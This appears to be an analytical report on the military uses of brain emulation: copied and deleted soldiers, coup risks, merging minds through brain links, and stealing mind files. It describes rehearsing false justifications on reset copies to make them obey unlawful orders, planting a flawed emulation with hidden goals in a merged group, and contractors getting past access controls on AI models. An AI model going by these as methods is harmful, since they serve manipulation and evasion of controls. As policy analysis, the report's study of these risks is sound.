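Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Copying alone does not produce one. A reader who commented on Hanson's later reply to Shulman pointed out that if every copy believes the individual comes first, the group gains nothing from agreeing about it. A thousand copies of a self-centred officer would compete for the same hardware, because "I want to live" refers to a different person in each copy, while "I want my country to win" means the same thing in all of them. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) makes this distinction for AIs. Copying a mind with a "non-indexical" goal, meaning one that does not depend on who holds it, produces a population that all wants the same thing.

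Shulman lists several outlooks that might lead a person to accept deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, rather than being the same person in some deeper sense. On this view, deleting a copy and restarting one saved the night before might be no worse than waking after a night's drinking with no memory of it. Others might see deletion as death and accept it anyway. A soldier willing to die once for her country might be willing to die a hundred million times, if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Even someone who cares only about their own future selves has a reason to want those selves to care about one another, and might train them to.

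As evidence, Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. This is weak evidence, because the machine leaves only one copy of the person, as Shulman acknowledges, whereas a deleted soldier would leave other copies running. An opinion about a thought experiment is also a poor guide to what someone would do with ten minutes left. But the state would need only one or two people, out of a population of millions, who really don't mind being deleted, because it could make all the others by copying them.

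Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, made a similar point against *The Age of Em* in Econlib (2016). He objected that Hanson predicts how emulations will behave from how typical humans behave, when Caplan expected people to copy the most docile humans. Armies seem especially likely to do this. Bostrom and Shulman warn that one unusually compliant person could be copied into an enormous exploited underclass, every member of which had consented. They conclude that informed consent would not reliably protect such minds.

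Hanson's version is gentler, because a copy can keep running after its work is done. Computational Complexity (2016) explains in a review of the book that a spur may accept a working life of a few minutes in exchange for a long retirement at a slower speed. Hanson assumes that running a mind at a hundredth of the speed costs about a hundredth as much. Hardware estimates for present chips don't support this, because memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, and a slow brain needs as much memory as a fast one. Retirement would be cheap only if engineers could run the retired copy from slower and cheaper storage.

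### Would competition favour superorganisms?

Shulman thinks that superorganisms would spread even if nobody set out to create them. If emulations did most paid work, people would keep making copies as long as a copy earned more than its hardware cost, until wages only just covered the rent on the chips. A lineage whose members accepted deletion would get more work from each chip, so it could outbid other lineages, and emulations that refused deletion could no longer afford to keep running. A superorganism could also profit more easily from its own training methods, because its members would refrain from multiplying too far, whereas an ordinary company would need courts and police to stop people pirating its best worker.

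One country could ban all this, but if economies doubled every few weeks, as Hanson has suggested they might, a country without a ban could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Others would then drop their bans or live under its influence. Shulman adds that a population indifferent to individual deaths might take military risks that no other would. He concludes that superorganisms would predominate unless a singleton, a single decision-making authority above all others in the world, prevented it.

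This argument assumes that emulations are the cheapest workers available. If AI is cheaper, it would outcompete even the most efficient lineage. The military proposal does not need this assumption, because a dictator could run a loyal guard of copies at a heavy loss, as dictators have often paid for loyalty.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson, who had written about the economics of emulation since 1994, replied in October 2011 in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He agreed that shared values help people coordinate, but doubted that they help very much or are easy to achieve.

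Hanson first observed that in both evolution and human organisations, successful systems enforce a lot of loyalty in small units and much less in large ones. Values are more integrated in one brain than in a family, and in a firm than in a nation. If sharing values were easy and useful at every scale, this pattern would be hard to explain. He also argued that creatures who want exactly the same thing may still coordinate badly. Two copies of a general who both want to relieve a city can still send their columns down the same road.

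In a large mind, values may be bound up with skills and memories. Hanson suspected that Shulman instead pictured them as a small file that could stay the same while everything else changed. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may drift apart too, and finding and correcting the drift could be expensive. Allowing only short-lived copies of one central mind would prevent drift, but those copies could not specialise. It may be impossible to merge what they learn in different jobs back into one mind, and whoever is best on average may be worse at each job than the best person for it. Hanson also argued that genes and culture have been fitting humans into loyal teams for a very long time, so selecting for even greater loyalty would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

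Finally, Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade would bring most of the same gains. An emulation could agree before copying that the new copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Society would need property rights anyway to stop other people's copies from stealing from it or enslaving it, and applying them within a group of copies would take little extra effort. He concluded that Shulman had shown at most that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's, which is far short of a group that spans a civilisation. In a later note, he conceded that all the workers in one range of jobs might be copies of the same highly trained person and so would coordinate a bit better.

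### Clans and copied teams

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects all the copies of one original human to form a clan, with most wages going to the thousand most productive clans. Members would trust their clan more than people today trust their families or an identical twin, so clans would become units of finance, law and politics. But a clan may also favour its own members at the expense of the firm or city it serves. In an Overcoming Bias post, Hanson compares this with the history of family clans, which industrial societies had to suppress because they encouraged nepotism and kept people from moving to the jobs that suited them. He expects firms and cities of emulations to avoid relying on any one clan for much the same reasons. A defence ministry would have even more reason to be careful, because an army drawn from one clan could put the clan before the country.

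Hanson expects people to copy whole teams most often, with members who start together, mix mainly with one another, and end or retire together. For an army, this may be better than copying the ideal soldier. In ACOUP's *Collections* (2026), the military historian Bret Devereaux distinguishes morale, a soldier's attachment to the cause, from cohesion, a unit's ability to hold together under pressure. He says that morale generally gets soldiers to a battlefield but does not keep them there. Frightened people instinctively scatter, but in a cohesive unit, he says, they look for safety in the group. Shulman's tests mostly select for something like morale. Copying a submarine crew after a year at sea would preserve the trust its members had built up. Copies in a distant data centre, with saved states elsewhere, would also have less to fear.

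### Where the disagreement lies

Hanson's objections are strong against a world economy run by superorganisms but weaker against an army. Soldiers coordinate mainly through orders, ranks and radios rather than shared goals, and a ruler needs their loyalty chiefly so that they obey. Contracts are also a poor substitute for that loyalty, because someone has to enforce them. A court backed by police can hold a shopkeeper to a contract, but if the police or the army break theirs, there may be nobody stronger to make them keep it.

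It is harder to judge how much of a burden detecting drift would be. Shulman's method avoids most of it, because a state that deletes every copy at the end of its shift need not find out which ones have changed. But deletion also erases what the copies learned, which matters more in some jobs than in others. A prison guard, a censor or the officer who turns a launch key could probably start each day from the same saved state and do the job well enough. A commander reset this way during a guerrilla war could not keep up with an enemy that learned every day.

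Hanson and Shulman's disagreement depends mainly on how much useful work copies can do without learning, and on whether emulations ever become cheap enough for competition among them to matter. On the first point, Shulman seems right about a narrow set of posts that matter a great deal to anyone planning to seize or keep power. On the second, the evidence now favours Hanson's conclusion, though because of progress in AI, a reason he did not give.

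### One soldier, a thousand times

Uniformity among copied soldiers could make it less likely that anyone refuses an unlawful order. As a made-up example, suppose a government gives such an order to 1,000 soldiers, each with a 1% chance of refusing. If they are 1,000 different people who decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.004%, so someone almost certainly refuses. If all 1,000 are copies in the same state and situation, they decide alike, and the chance of any refusal stays near 1%.

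| Different people in the force | Copies of each | Chance that at least one soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.996% |

The average number of refusals is ten in every row. About ten of 1,000 different people refuse each time, whereas copies of a single person all refuse together on one occasion in 100 and none refuse on the other 99.

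Real forces would fall somewhere between these extremes. Living soldiers influence one another, so their decisions are not independent. Copies at different posts would see different things, so they would begin to diverge at once. The result also depends on the source of the 1%. If it reflects uncertainty about what kind of person the soldier is, all the copies would make the same choice. If it comes from chance events in the brain at the moment of decision, and each copy runs with its own random noise, a thousand copies would decide independently and at least one would almost certainly refuse.

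A single refusal can stop a coup if the person who refuses warns parliament in time. Often one refusal isn't enough, and then copying matters most when the order is one that most soldiers would reject. Suppose each soldier has a 60% chance of refusing, and the plot needs half of them to obey. The chance of success is less than one in a billion with 1,000 soldiers who decide independently, but 40% with 1,000 copies of one soldier who all make the same choice.

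A plotter who controlled the saved state could also rehearse. Technicians could start one copy, give it the order with a false justification, watch what it did and reset it. Suppose the copy sees through 99 justifications out of 100. Trying 300 different ones would give the plotter a 95% chance of finding one that works. At $40,000 an hour, 300 one-hour rehearsals would cost $12 million. The plotter could then use that justification on the whole force at once. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experiments on exact copies could reveal psychological weaknesses and help perfect attacks that would work against an entire clan.

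An enemy could exploit the same weakness. If copies of one officer command every sector, a feint that fools one of them may fool them all at once. A saboteur who secretly altered the saved state would alter every soldier started from it afterwards. Armies already run this kind of risk with equipment, when one fault grounds a whole fleet of aircraft, but human crews have so far differed enough for some of them to notice a problem.

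### Coups and permanent dictatorship

Soldiers who refused to fire on crowds have brought down rulers, as in Petrograd in 1917, and fear of such refusals makes other rulers more careful. Bostrom and Shulman expect that better tools for coordination, including populations of minds with identical motives, could make despots harder to overthrow. Despots would then have less reason to accommodate either the elite or the public. Hanson is much less worried about such populations, but he also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among emulations, partly because a leader could fill positions of trust with short-lived copies of himself.

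A copy of an ambitious ruler is ambitious too, and may not accept the original's rule. Running each copy for a day or less would reduce the danger, since it would have little time to organise a revolt. Rulers might be safer with copies of a devoted bodyguard than with copies of themselves.

Shulman imagined surveillance so thorough that there might be one copy for every other resident. The world's present chips could run enough copies to watch a town of about 2,000 people. Even if engineers compressed emulations a thousandfold, those chips would only be enough for a country with about as many people as Slovenia. AI could do the watching with far less computing power. With emulation, the realistic danger is a few dozen copies in the posts that determine whether a coup succeeds, such as the palace guard, the signals centre and the command of nuclear weapons. Uniform AI forces would raise the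 same problem on a much larger scale and probably sooner. Bostrom and Shulman say nobody should build autonomous security or military forces unless several groups in society jointly supervise and control them.

Whether such a regime could last forever is more doubtful. Shulman listed "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism" among the possible results, because enforcers who restart from the same state never grow old or lose faith. The writer Holden Karnofsky has argued that digital people could make societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he names this as one of the weakest points in his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". In an exchange under an Overcoming Bias post, one participant was much more worried about digital societies that can reset themselves if there were also a world government, or a few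 closely coordinated ones, and if space settlements could easily defend themselves against outside attack. This suggests that permanence would require conditions of that sort, since an unchanging regime would otherwise face rivals that kept changing.

An army of copies would depend on the engineers at the power stations and data centres, who could stop it by turning off the machines. A ruler would therefore have to fear those engineers, even if the generals were no longer a threat.

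Shulman lists protecting a constitution among the possible uses of the same methods. If the testers chose a person who refused unlawful orders in every staged situation, a coup would fail because every copy would refuse to join it. Hanson suggests that a police copy could search private records, report only the crimes it found and then be erased, so that no officer remembered the rest. Copying spreads whatever traits the testers select through the whole force, so the choice of testers matters more than the technology. A legislature could keep control of the saved mind that was approved for copying, or require copies of several people, each chosen by a different body. If ten originals each had an even chance of refusing an unlawful order, and decided independently, at least one group of copies would refuse 99.9% of the time.

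### Copying commanders and specialists

Armies lose skills they can't quickly replace. It takes decades to produce a good submarine captain, and a country may have only a handful of people who can disarm an unusual bomb or speak the language of a remote border region. Because scanning destroys the brain, an army would probably scan such people at death or retirement. Emulation would then preserve their skills as well as let the army copy them. The case for emulation is strongest for knowledge these people never wrote down, since AI may learn the rest.

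Copies of one commander could predict each other's decisions better than a staff of strangers could. If jamming cut the radio links between three headquarters, the copy at each one could ask what it would do in the others' place and have a good chance of being right. These predictions would become less accurate as the copies' experiences diverged, so they would be most reliable in the first days of a campaign. An enemy who had studied the original commander could make some of the same predictions.

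An army that relied on copies of one officer would lose the benefit of a second opinion. Suppose an officer judges correctly 80% of the time. If three different officers vote and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time, and with eleven officers it is right about 99% of the time. Three copies with the same information are still right only 80% of the time, and so are eleven. Real officers attend the same academies and share some blind spots, so the actual gain from a mixed staff is smaller. But copies would share all the blind spots they had when they were saved. They might also find their own agreement reassuring, which would be worse than not voting.

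Giving the copies different information or roles would help, since one could argue the enemy's side, but it would not give them different minds. Hanson expects successful teams of emulations to combine people of similar age and background who think in different ways. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, reports that he still expects emulated society as a whole to be more conformist than ours, since most of an emulation's companions would be near-copies of itself or members of long-established clans. An army that wanted good advice would therefore choose several originals who disagreed, giving up some of the uniform loyalty that made copying attractive.

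### If the copies refuse

A copy wakes remembering that it agreed to the job a moment earlier, and presumably it still agrees, which makes it more willing at the start than most conscripts. But the person who agreed expected both to live on as the original and to be deleted as the copy, and the copy now knows it is the one to be deleted. Some volunteers would discover only then that they minded. Testers could screen out these volunteers in advance, as long as the copies used in the tests believed they would really be deleted.

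Armies keep discipline partly through fear of punishment, which would work poorly on copies who had already accepted deletion. Bostrom and Shulman note that groups of such copies would challenge any legal system that relies on individual punishment, and that the law might have to target the group or whoever created it. A commander could not frighten a disobedient copy much by threatening to delete it an hour early. Threatening to keep it running in misery might work, but carrying out the threat would be torture, and the other copies would know that it could happen to them.

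Mutiny might also be easier to organise among copies. A living soldier who thinks about refusing an order doesn't know whether others will refuse too, and may obey for fear of standing alone. A copy can reason that the others started from the same state, have received the same order and are probably reaching the same conclusion, so it could refuse without sending a message that officers might intercept. A state that relied on a single lineage would then lose its whole force at once. Restarting from the saved state would not help, because the new copies would refuse the same order for the same reasons. The state would have to change the order, lie about it, or restore an earlier version of the person who had not yet learned enough to object.

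## What would merging minds add to military coordination?

Copies of one officer start with the same knowledge, but what each one learns afterwards stays with that copy. Merging would let the others use it, and would also let people who are not copies of one another pool their knowledge. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) describe how engineers might do this. They aim to show that merging is possible in principle, and deliberately leave out most of the practical detail. They imagine connections between brains like those that join neurons within one brain, and expect that eventually each mind could consciously recall anything the others could.

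### Splitting a brain in reverse

The idea of merging minds comes from epilepsy surgery, in which surgeons sometimes treat severe cases by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when researchers show such a patient the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. Only "dog" reaches the left half, which controls speech, so the patient reports seeing only "dog". When the researchers ask for a drawing with the left hand, which the right half controls, the patient draws a fire, but the patient never reports a hot dog.

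Sotala and Valpola reason that if cutting the corpus callosum produces two minds with separate knowledge and attention, joining two brains with enough fibres should produce one mind. The corpus callosum has 200 to 250 million fibres, and they guess that merging would need a similar number, and probably at least millions.

Newer evidence suggests that a fraction of the corpus callosum can be enough to keep the two hemispheres working together. Bekir and colleagues compared three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum with a fourth, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. The tests included naming an object held in the left hand and pointing on one hand to the spot the experimenter had touched on the other. The researchers expected BT to pass only the visual tests, but he showed no sign of disconnection on any of them. According to *New findings in split-brain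 science* (Fernandez, 2025), scans showed normal, synchronised activity across BT's brain, and the researchers think his brain had rerouted its signals in the years since the operation.

The corpus callosum is roughly seven centimetres long, so the centimetre BT has left probably contains tens of millions of fibres, and nobody knows how few would be enough. The two halves of his brain had also worked together for 22 years before the operation. Two strangers' brains would have no such history, so his recovery is weak evidence that a thin link could merge them.

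### Cables, implants or software

Sotala and Valpola consider three ways to connect minds. The simplest is to wire two living brains together. They expect this to create a single mind with one focus of attention, because a biological brain does not seem able to support several conscious trains of thought at once. After disconnection, each person would lose access to what the other knew. Two lookouts joined this way might watch less well than two separate ones, since they could attend to only one thing at a time.

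They prefer to go through an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex that a person would carry and connect to the brain with an implant. Their case rests on three assumptions:

- Most of the cortex runs variations of one basic procedure, so engineers would not have to copy hundreds. In young animals, for example, the area that normally handles hearing developed visual responses after experimenters connected it to fibres from the eyes.
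- Attention works by competition. Each area of cortex has several possible interpretations of its input, and signals from other areas tip the balance until most of the cortex represents the same thing. A device that followed the same rule, with enough connections, could take part in the same thought.
- The brain already moves memories from one area to another, so memories could also move into the device.

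All three would have to be true, and neuroscientists dispute the first. The brain and device would also have to learn to interpret each other's signals, which Sotala and Valpola expect to take months or years. After that, two people whose devices used a standard format could link up immediately, without another learning period. The device might also keep several trains of thought separate while storing the knowledge gained in all of them. As the person's brain aged, the device could gradually take over its work. That would be a way to make an emulation without killing the person for a scan, though engineers would also have to replace the parts of the brain outside the cortex.

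The last route is to emulate both people first. Connecting a neuron in one emulation to a neuron in the other might then be no harder than connecting two neurons in the same emulation. If 250 million fibres each carried one to five signals a second, and each signal took about 40 bits to describe, the link would have to carry 10 to 50 gigabits a second. An optical cable can carry that much, but ordinary battlefield radios cannot. Signals take roughly ten milliseconds to cross between the halves of a living brain, and in that time light travels about 2,000 kilometres through a cable. Two emulated officers running at normal speed could therefore merge from different cities, provided the cable between them stayed intact.

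Sotala and Valpola expected a physical exocortex to come before full uploading, because medical funding would produce better implants anyway. It has, but they are still far from what merging would need.

### How far brain links have come

Ye, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces*, had one person steer two mice. The person looked at one of eight targets, each flickering at its own rate and standing for a pair of commands, such as "first mouse left, second mouse right". Scalp electrodes picked up the matching rhythm in the person's brain, and a neural network identified the target. A computer then sent a small current into a movement area of each mouse's brain for one second. Stimulating one side of the brain made the mouse turn toward the opposite side. Two pairs of mice each completed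 80 trials, moving as intended in 95% and 97.5% of them.

The link was accurate but slow. A choice among eight commands carries three bits of information, and a trial took about four seconds, so the link carried less than one bit a second. The current made the mice turn without conveying the person's intention in any form they could understand, and the person could have steered them just as well by pressing buttons.

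Links between people have been equally narrow. In *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, Rao, Stocco and colleagues (2014) detected when one person imagined a movement and then sent a magnetic pulse to a second person's motor cortex, which let the two play a computer game together. In BrainNet, which Hildt (2019) describes in *Multi-Person Brain-To-Brain Interfaces*, two people each sent a third a yes or a no on whether to rotate a block in a game like Tetris. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a recent review, overstates this result when it calls BrainNet "a new stage of multi-brain cooperation".

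An experiment on rats came closer to sharing a memory. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* reports that Deadwyler and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, while trained rats did a short-term memory task. Untrained rats did better at the task when the team transmitted that activity to their brains. This suggests that one animal's brain can use a pattern from another's, at least for a simple task that both are doing. The result is still far from giving one person another's memory of a conversation.

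*Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet* (Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues, 2015) describes how a computer combined brain signals from two or three monkeys to move one virtual arm. With long training, the animals' behaviour became better coordinated and their brain activity more correlated. But the computer only combined their signals and did not give any monkey access to what another knew. A bomber crew with a shared display and a lot of practice might gain much the same benefit without surgery.

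A large gap remains even with the best recent implant. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface* (2025) describes a flexible chip, 12 millimetres square, that rests on the surface of the brain. It can record from up to 1,024 of its 65,536 electrodes at once, and its developers tested it for up to two weeks in pigs and two months in monkeys. An abstract about the same device, *Stable, chronic in-vivo recordings* (2024), lists 16,384 channels for stimulating the brain. The table compares these figures with those for a 2006 implant, cited by Sotala and Valpola, that let a paralysed man control a robotic hand.

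| Link | Channels | Increase needed to reach 1 million | Increase needed to reach 250 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human implant, 2006 | 96 | 10,000 times | 2.6 million times |
| Surface chip, recording at once | 1,024 | 1,000 times | 240,000 times |
| Surface chip, stimulation | 16,384 | 60 times | 15,000 times |

Recording is therefore three orders of magnitude short of Sotala and Valpola's minimum and more than five short of the whole corpus callosum. The gap is wider than these figures suggest, because a surface electrode averages the activity of many neurons, while a fibre carries the signals of one. Going from 96 channels to 1,024 took 19 years. If channel counts keep multiplying at that rate, implants would reach a million channels in about 55 years and 250 million in about a century. This forecast is weak because it rests on two data points, and AI may speed up the engineering, but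 the gap is so large that merging living soldiers is probably a long way off.

Human trials are at an earlier stage. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink, Musk's implant company, has had more than 30 participants and has approval for its first pivotal trial, which aims to let paralysed people control devices. Its Blindsight device, which would write simple images into the visual cortex of blind people, had not been implanted in anyone as of early December, according to *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026). In a safety review, *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) found that patient groups were small and long-term monitoring was incomplete, and warned against treating any design as generally safe. An army could justify that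 risk much more easily for a paralysed veteran than for a healthy officer.

### Sharing memories or becoming one mind

Sotala and Valpola ask in one line whether merging minds would have military value, perhaps in espionage or battlefield coordination, and whether it could lead to arms races, but they don't answer. The military uses in the table and the examples after it are this report's extensions of their civilian cases.

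| Degree of merging | What the minds share | What stays separate | Possible military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light link | Occasional sensations or ideas | Memory, attention and goals | A gunner sees what a scout sees |
| Copied memories | Selected knowledge and skills | Attention and, perhaps, goals | A recruit learns from a veteran |
| Shared memory, several trains of thought | Everything any of them can recall | Attention | Staff officers work on different problems with one memory |
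| Full merging | Everything | Nothing | One commander has several people's expertise |

Copying memories would be enough for many purposes, and the recipient would remain a distinct person. But Sotala and Valpola leave open whether memories can be copied without values. A veteran's knowledge of an enemy might be hard to separate from the veteran's hatred of it or sympathy for it.

If Albert and Bob fully merge into "Albob", some theories of personal identity hold that both survive, while others hold that a new person has replaced them. Albob might feel like both, since he would remember both lives. An army would have to decide whether Albert's oath still bound Albob, and whether it bound Bob after the two separated. Sotala and Valpola also ask whether merging people by force would amount to murder. They expect emulations that care little about their own identity to merge more readily, gain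 an advantage and multiply. Their argument and Carl Shulman's similar one about superorganisms both fail if AI does the same work more cheaply.

### What a merged staff could do

The most obvious gain is a shared picture of the battle. People in groups often duplicate work or leave it undone because they don't know what the others are doing. A logistics officer may send a convoy over a bridge that an intelligence officer knows has collapsed. If the two had merged, whoever planned the route would remember the collapse. Digital maps and radios already prevent many such mistakes, so merging would help most with things that are hard to put on a map, such as a scout's sense that a village is too quiet.

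Merging could do more for specialists. Sotala and Valpola imagine an economist who has merged with a physicist and notices a connection between the two fields that neither could have seen alone. Without merging, one would have to explain a great deal to the other, and they would first have to know the explanation was worth the time. Similarly, a sonar operator might have noticed a strange rhythm in a submarine's noise while an engineer knew how a certain pump sounds when it wears out, but neither would know to ask the other. A staff of 100 specialists has 4,950 possible pairs, too many for every pair to brief each other on everything.

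This is the best argument for merging, because ordinary briefings depend on someone knowing what is relevant. AI weakens the argument, since a system that had read every report could find the link between the noise and the pump if both people had written down what they knew. Merging would still have an advantage where the operator had only a hunch.

Allies might also merge officers to check each other's commitment. Sotala and Valpola suggest that a mind devoted to Finland's economic interests might merge with one devoted to Sweden's, since the two goals rarely conflict. Once they had merged, neither could betray the other. Merging two allied generals would show what the generals intended, but their governments could still abandon the alliance, or could have lied to the generals beforehand. People can also be wrong about how far they agree. In another of Sotala and Valpola's examples, two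 minds that both support communism might discover after merging that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Two generals who both wanted victory could similarly discover that they had different borders in mind.

The last claimed benefit is less free-riding. In a large group, one member's effort barely changes the result, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Members of a coalition do this when each hopes that another will hold the most dangerous part of the front. Merged commanders would have one set of interests and no reason to hold back. But the soldiers who would fight there and the voters at home would not have merged, so they would still want another member of the coalition to take that part of the front.

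### Merging compared with copying

Copying gives an army more of the same person, while merging combines what different people know. Each could make up for a weakness in the other. Deleting copies at the end of a shift keeps them loyal but loses what they learned, and Robin Hanson doubted that anyone could merge the lessons of different jobs back into one mind. If merging worked, an army could have ten copies of an analyst each study a different port, then merge them into one analyst who knew all ten.

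Merging minds should be much easier with copies than with strangers. Two people who both know the word "bridge" store it in different patterns of connections, and no neuron in one brain has an exact counterpart in the other, so adding one person's connections to the other's would produce noise. Work such as *Unsupervised method for representation transfer from one brain to another* aims to translate patterns of activity between brains, but translating the connections that store a lifetime's memories would be much harder.

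Two copies, by contrast, begin with the same neurons and synapses. Engineers could list what had changed in each copy since the saved state and apply both lists to that state. If each copy has changed a random 1% of its synapses, only 1% of its changes fall on synapses that the other has also changed. If each has changed 30%, 30% of its changes do. Copies doing similar work would probably change many of the same synapses, so the real overlap would be greater. Even changes to different synapses could interfere, because a memory depends on many synapses together. In artificial neural networks, a shared starting point does seem to help. Averaging two networks trained further from the same starting point often gives one that works, whereas averaging two trained separately from scratch usually does not. Nobody has tried anything similar on a brain model that learns.

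Sotala and Valpola do not know what kind of merging would leave the resulting mind sane. They note that engineers could search for one by experimenting on copies, as Shulman proposed. An army that did so would create many damaged people.

### Second opinions and secrets

A merged staff would have one opinion, so, like a staff of copies, it could not correct its mistakes by majority vote. Merging would help with mistakes caused by missing information, since the merged mind would know everything its members knew. But bad assumptions would do more harm, because no separate member would remain to question them. If merging also left the staff with a single focus of attention, it could miss an attack on one flank while concentrating on the other.

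Merging minds would also make blame harder to assign. For *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025) asked 33 participants, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, which problems might arise as armies use AI to enhance soldiers. Their list of 12 included networks of connected brains, partly because such networks could make individual responsibility unclear. If a merged staff ordered a massacre, a court might be unable to determine which member had made the decision.

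The greatest drawback would be weaker secrecy. Armies limit the damage from spies and captured soldiers by telling each person only what the job requires. Suppose 20 officers each know one secret and each has a 2% chance of capture, independently of the others. If captors learn everything a prisoner knows, the enemy will learn 2% of the secrets on average. If the officers have merged their memories and each carries all 20 secrets, a single capture exposes everything. The chance of at least one capture is 33%, so the expected loss is about 17 times as large. Captors might not be able to extract everything, but Sotala and Valpola warn that trusting someone with secrets becomes much riskier if they can.

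An enemy might infiltrate a merged group without capturing any of its members. Sotala and Valpola suggest that someone could build a deliberately flawed emulation and send it to join the group, carrying false information, hidden goals or a defect that disrupted the merger. A merged spy would remember what everyone else knew, whereas a spy in an ordinary headquarters has to steal documents and avoid suspicion. The group would also know what the spy knew, so the plan would work best with an emulation that sincerely believed its false information and did not know who had sent it.

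Direct links between living brains might be safer in one respect. If Sotala and Valpola are right that people lose access to each other's knowledge when the link ends, an officer captured afterwards could not reveal everything the others knew. But the officer might still remember conclusions the group had reached while linked, including the plan of attack.

An army could also try to filter what passed between minds, for example by sharing the positions of enemy tanks but not the names of agents. Engineers would have to find each secret among trillions of synapses and block everything from which the others could infer it. A strict filter would also remove much of the reason to merge, since merging helps the sonar operator and the engineer by sharing memories that nobody knew in advance would matter. Merging is therefore much better suited to small groups whose members are already allowed to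 know one another's secrets, such as the crew of a single submarine, than to a general staff.

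## How would spying change if minds were files?

The saved state of an emulated officer would hold everything the officer knows in a single file. To get that knowledge from a living officer, a spy has to recruit the officer, bug the office or kidnap the officer, and someone may notice. A thief would only need to copy the file, and could then run the copy in another country or replace the original with an altered version for its owner to restart. An attacker could also lock the file and demand a ransom, or erase it.

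Nobody has a human emulation to steal, so the nearest evidence comes from the weights of AI models, which are the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Weights are also valuable files that rival states would like to have.

### Carrying off a mind

A detailed emulation that can learn takes up about 3.5 petabytes, far more than an AI model. The table shows how long a thief would need to copy various files over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, using the sizes estimated earlier.

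| What the thief copies | Size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier AI model | Up to 1.3 terabytes | 17 minutes |
| An emulation compressed to fit on 20 chips | 1.6 terabytes | 21 minutes |
| Changes since an earlier theft, if 1% of synapses differ | 35 terabytes | 8 hours |
| A whole detailed emulation | 3.5 petabytes | 32 days |
| The raw images from scanning one brain | 2 zettabytes | 50,000 years |

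A mind file's size therefore gives it some protection. Limiting a data centre's outgoing traffic could make the theft take years, and an insider would have to carry out about 120 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. But an owner who keeps backups in another city has to send petabytes there anyway, and a thief who tapped that link would add no suspicious traffic. Once a thief had a copy, keeping it up to date would also be much easier.

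The thief would then need 20,000 to 40,000 chips to run the stolen mind. A criminal gang wouldn't have that many, so it could only sell the mind, but China could easily spare them.

### Stealing the computers

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the risks of emulation depend strongly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They were concerned with the theft of processor time as well as files. Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing power, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing power is easy to steal.

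An emulated force exists only while its computers run it, so a state that took over a rival's data centres could shut down the rival's copies and start its own. Governments could no longer judge one another's strength by counting chips, because a state with few chips and excellent hackers might gain a large force overnight.

The hardware estimates make it less likely that thieves would run a detailed emulation on stolen processor time. Such thieves usually infect scattered computers whose owners don't notice. Holding one mind would take about 220,000 home computers with 16 gigabytes of memory each, and they would have to exchange results after every 100-microsecond step of the simulation. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds over the internet, the mind would run 500 times slower than a living brain, and a minute of thought would take more than eight hours. Sending messages in batches would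 help, but to run an officer's mind fast enough to be useful, a thief would still have to take over most of a large data centre, whose owner charges for its use and would probably notice.

An emulation compressed to 20 chips could hide on a small part of any big cloud company's network. Eckersley and Sandberg's worry would then apply in full. The same compression that would make large emulated forces affordable would also make them easier to steal and hide.

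### How well companies guard valuable files

In a 2024 report for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security for model weights. They found 38 distinct attack routes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Level 1 stops amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and some insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that a leading state has made a priority target.

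OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known AI companies, are well below level 5. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report from December that rated both at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in August Anthropic had described state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and had said that no frontier developer could reliably stop them. That admission is better evidence than the disputed score, because Anthropic had an incentive to overstate its security.

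An outsider can also use a mind without taking the file. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026 and closed it the same day. Nobody took any weights. If the model had been an emulated general, the contractors could have questioned it during those weeks.

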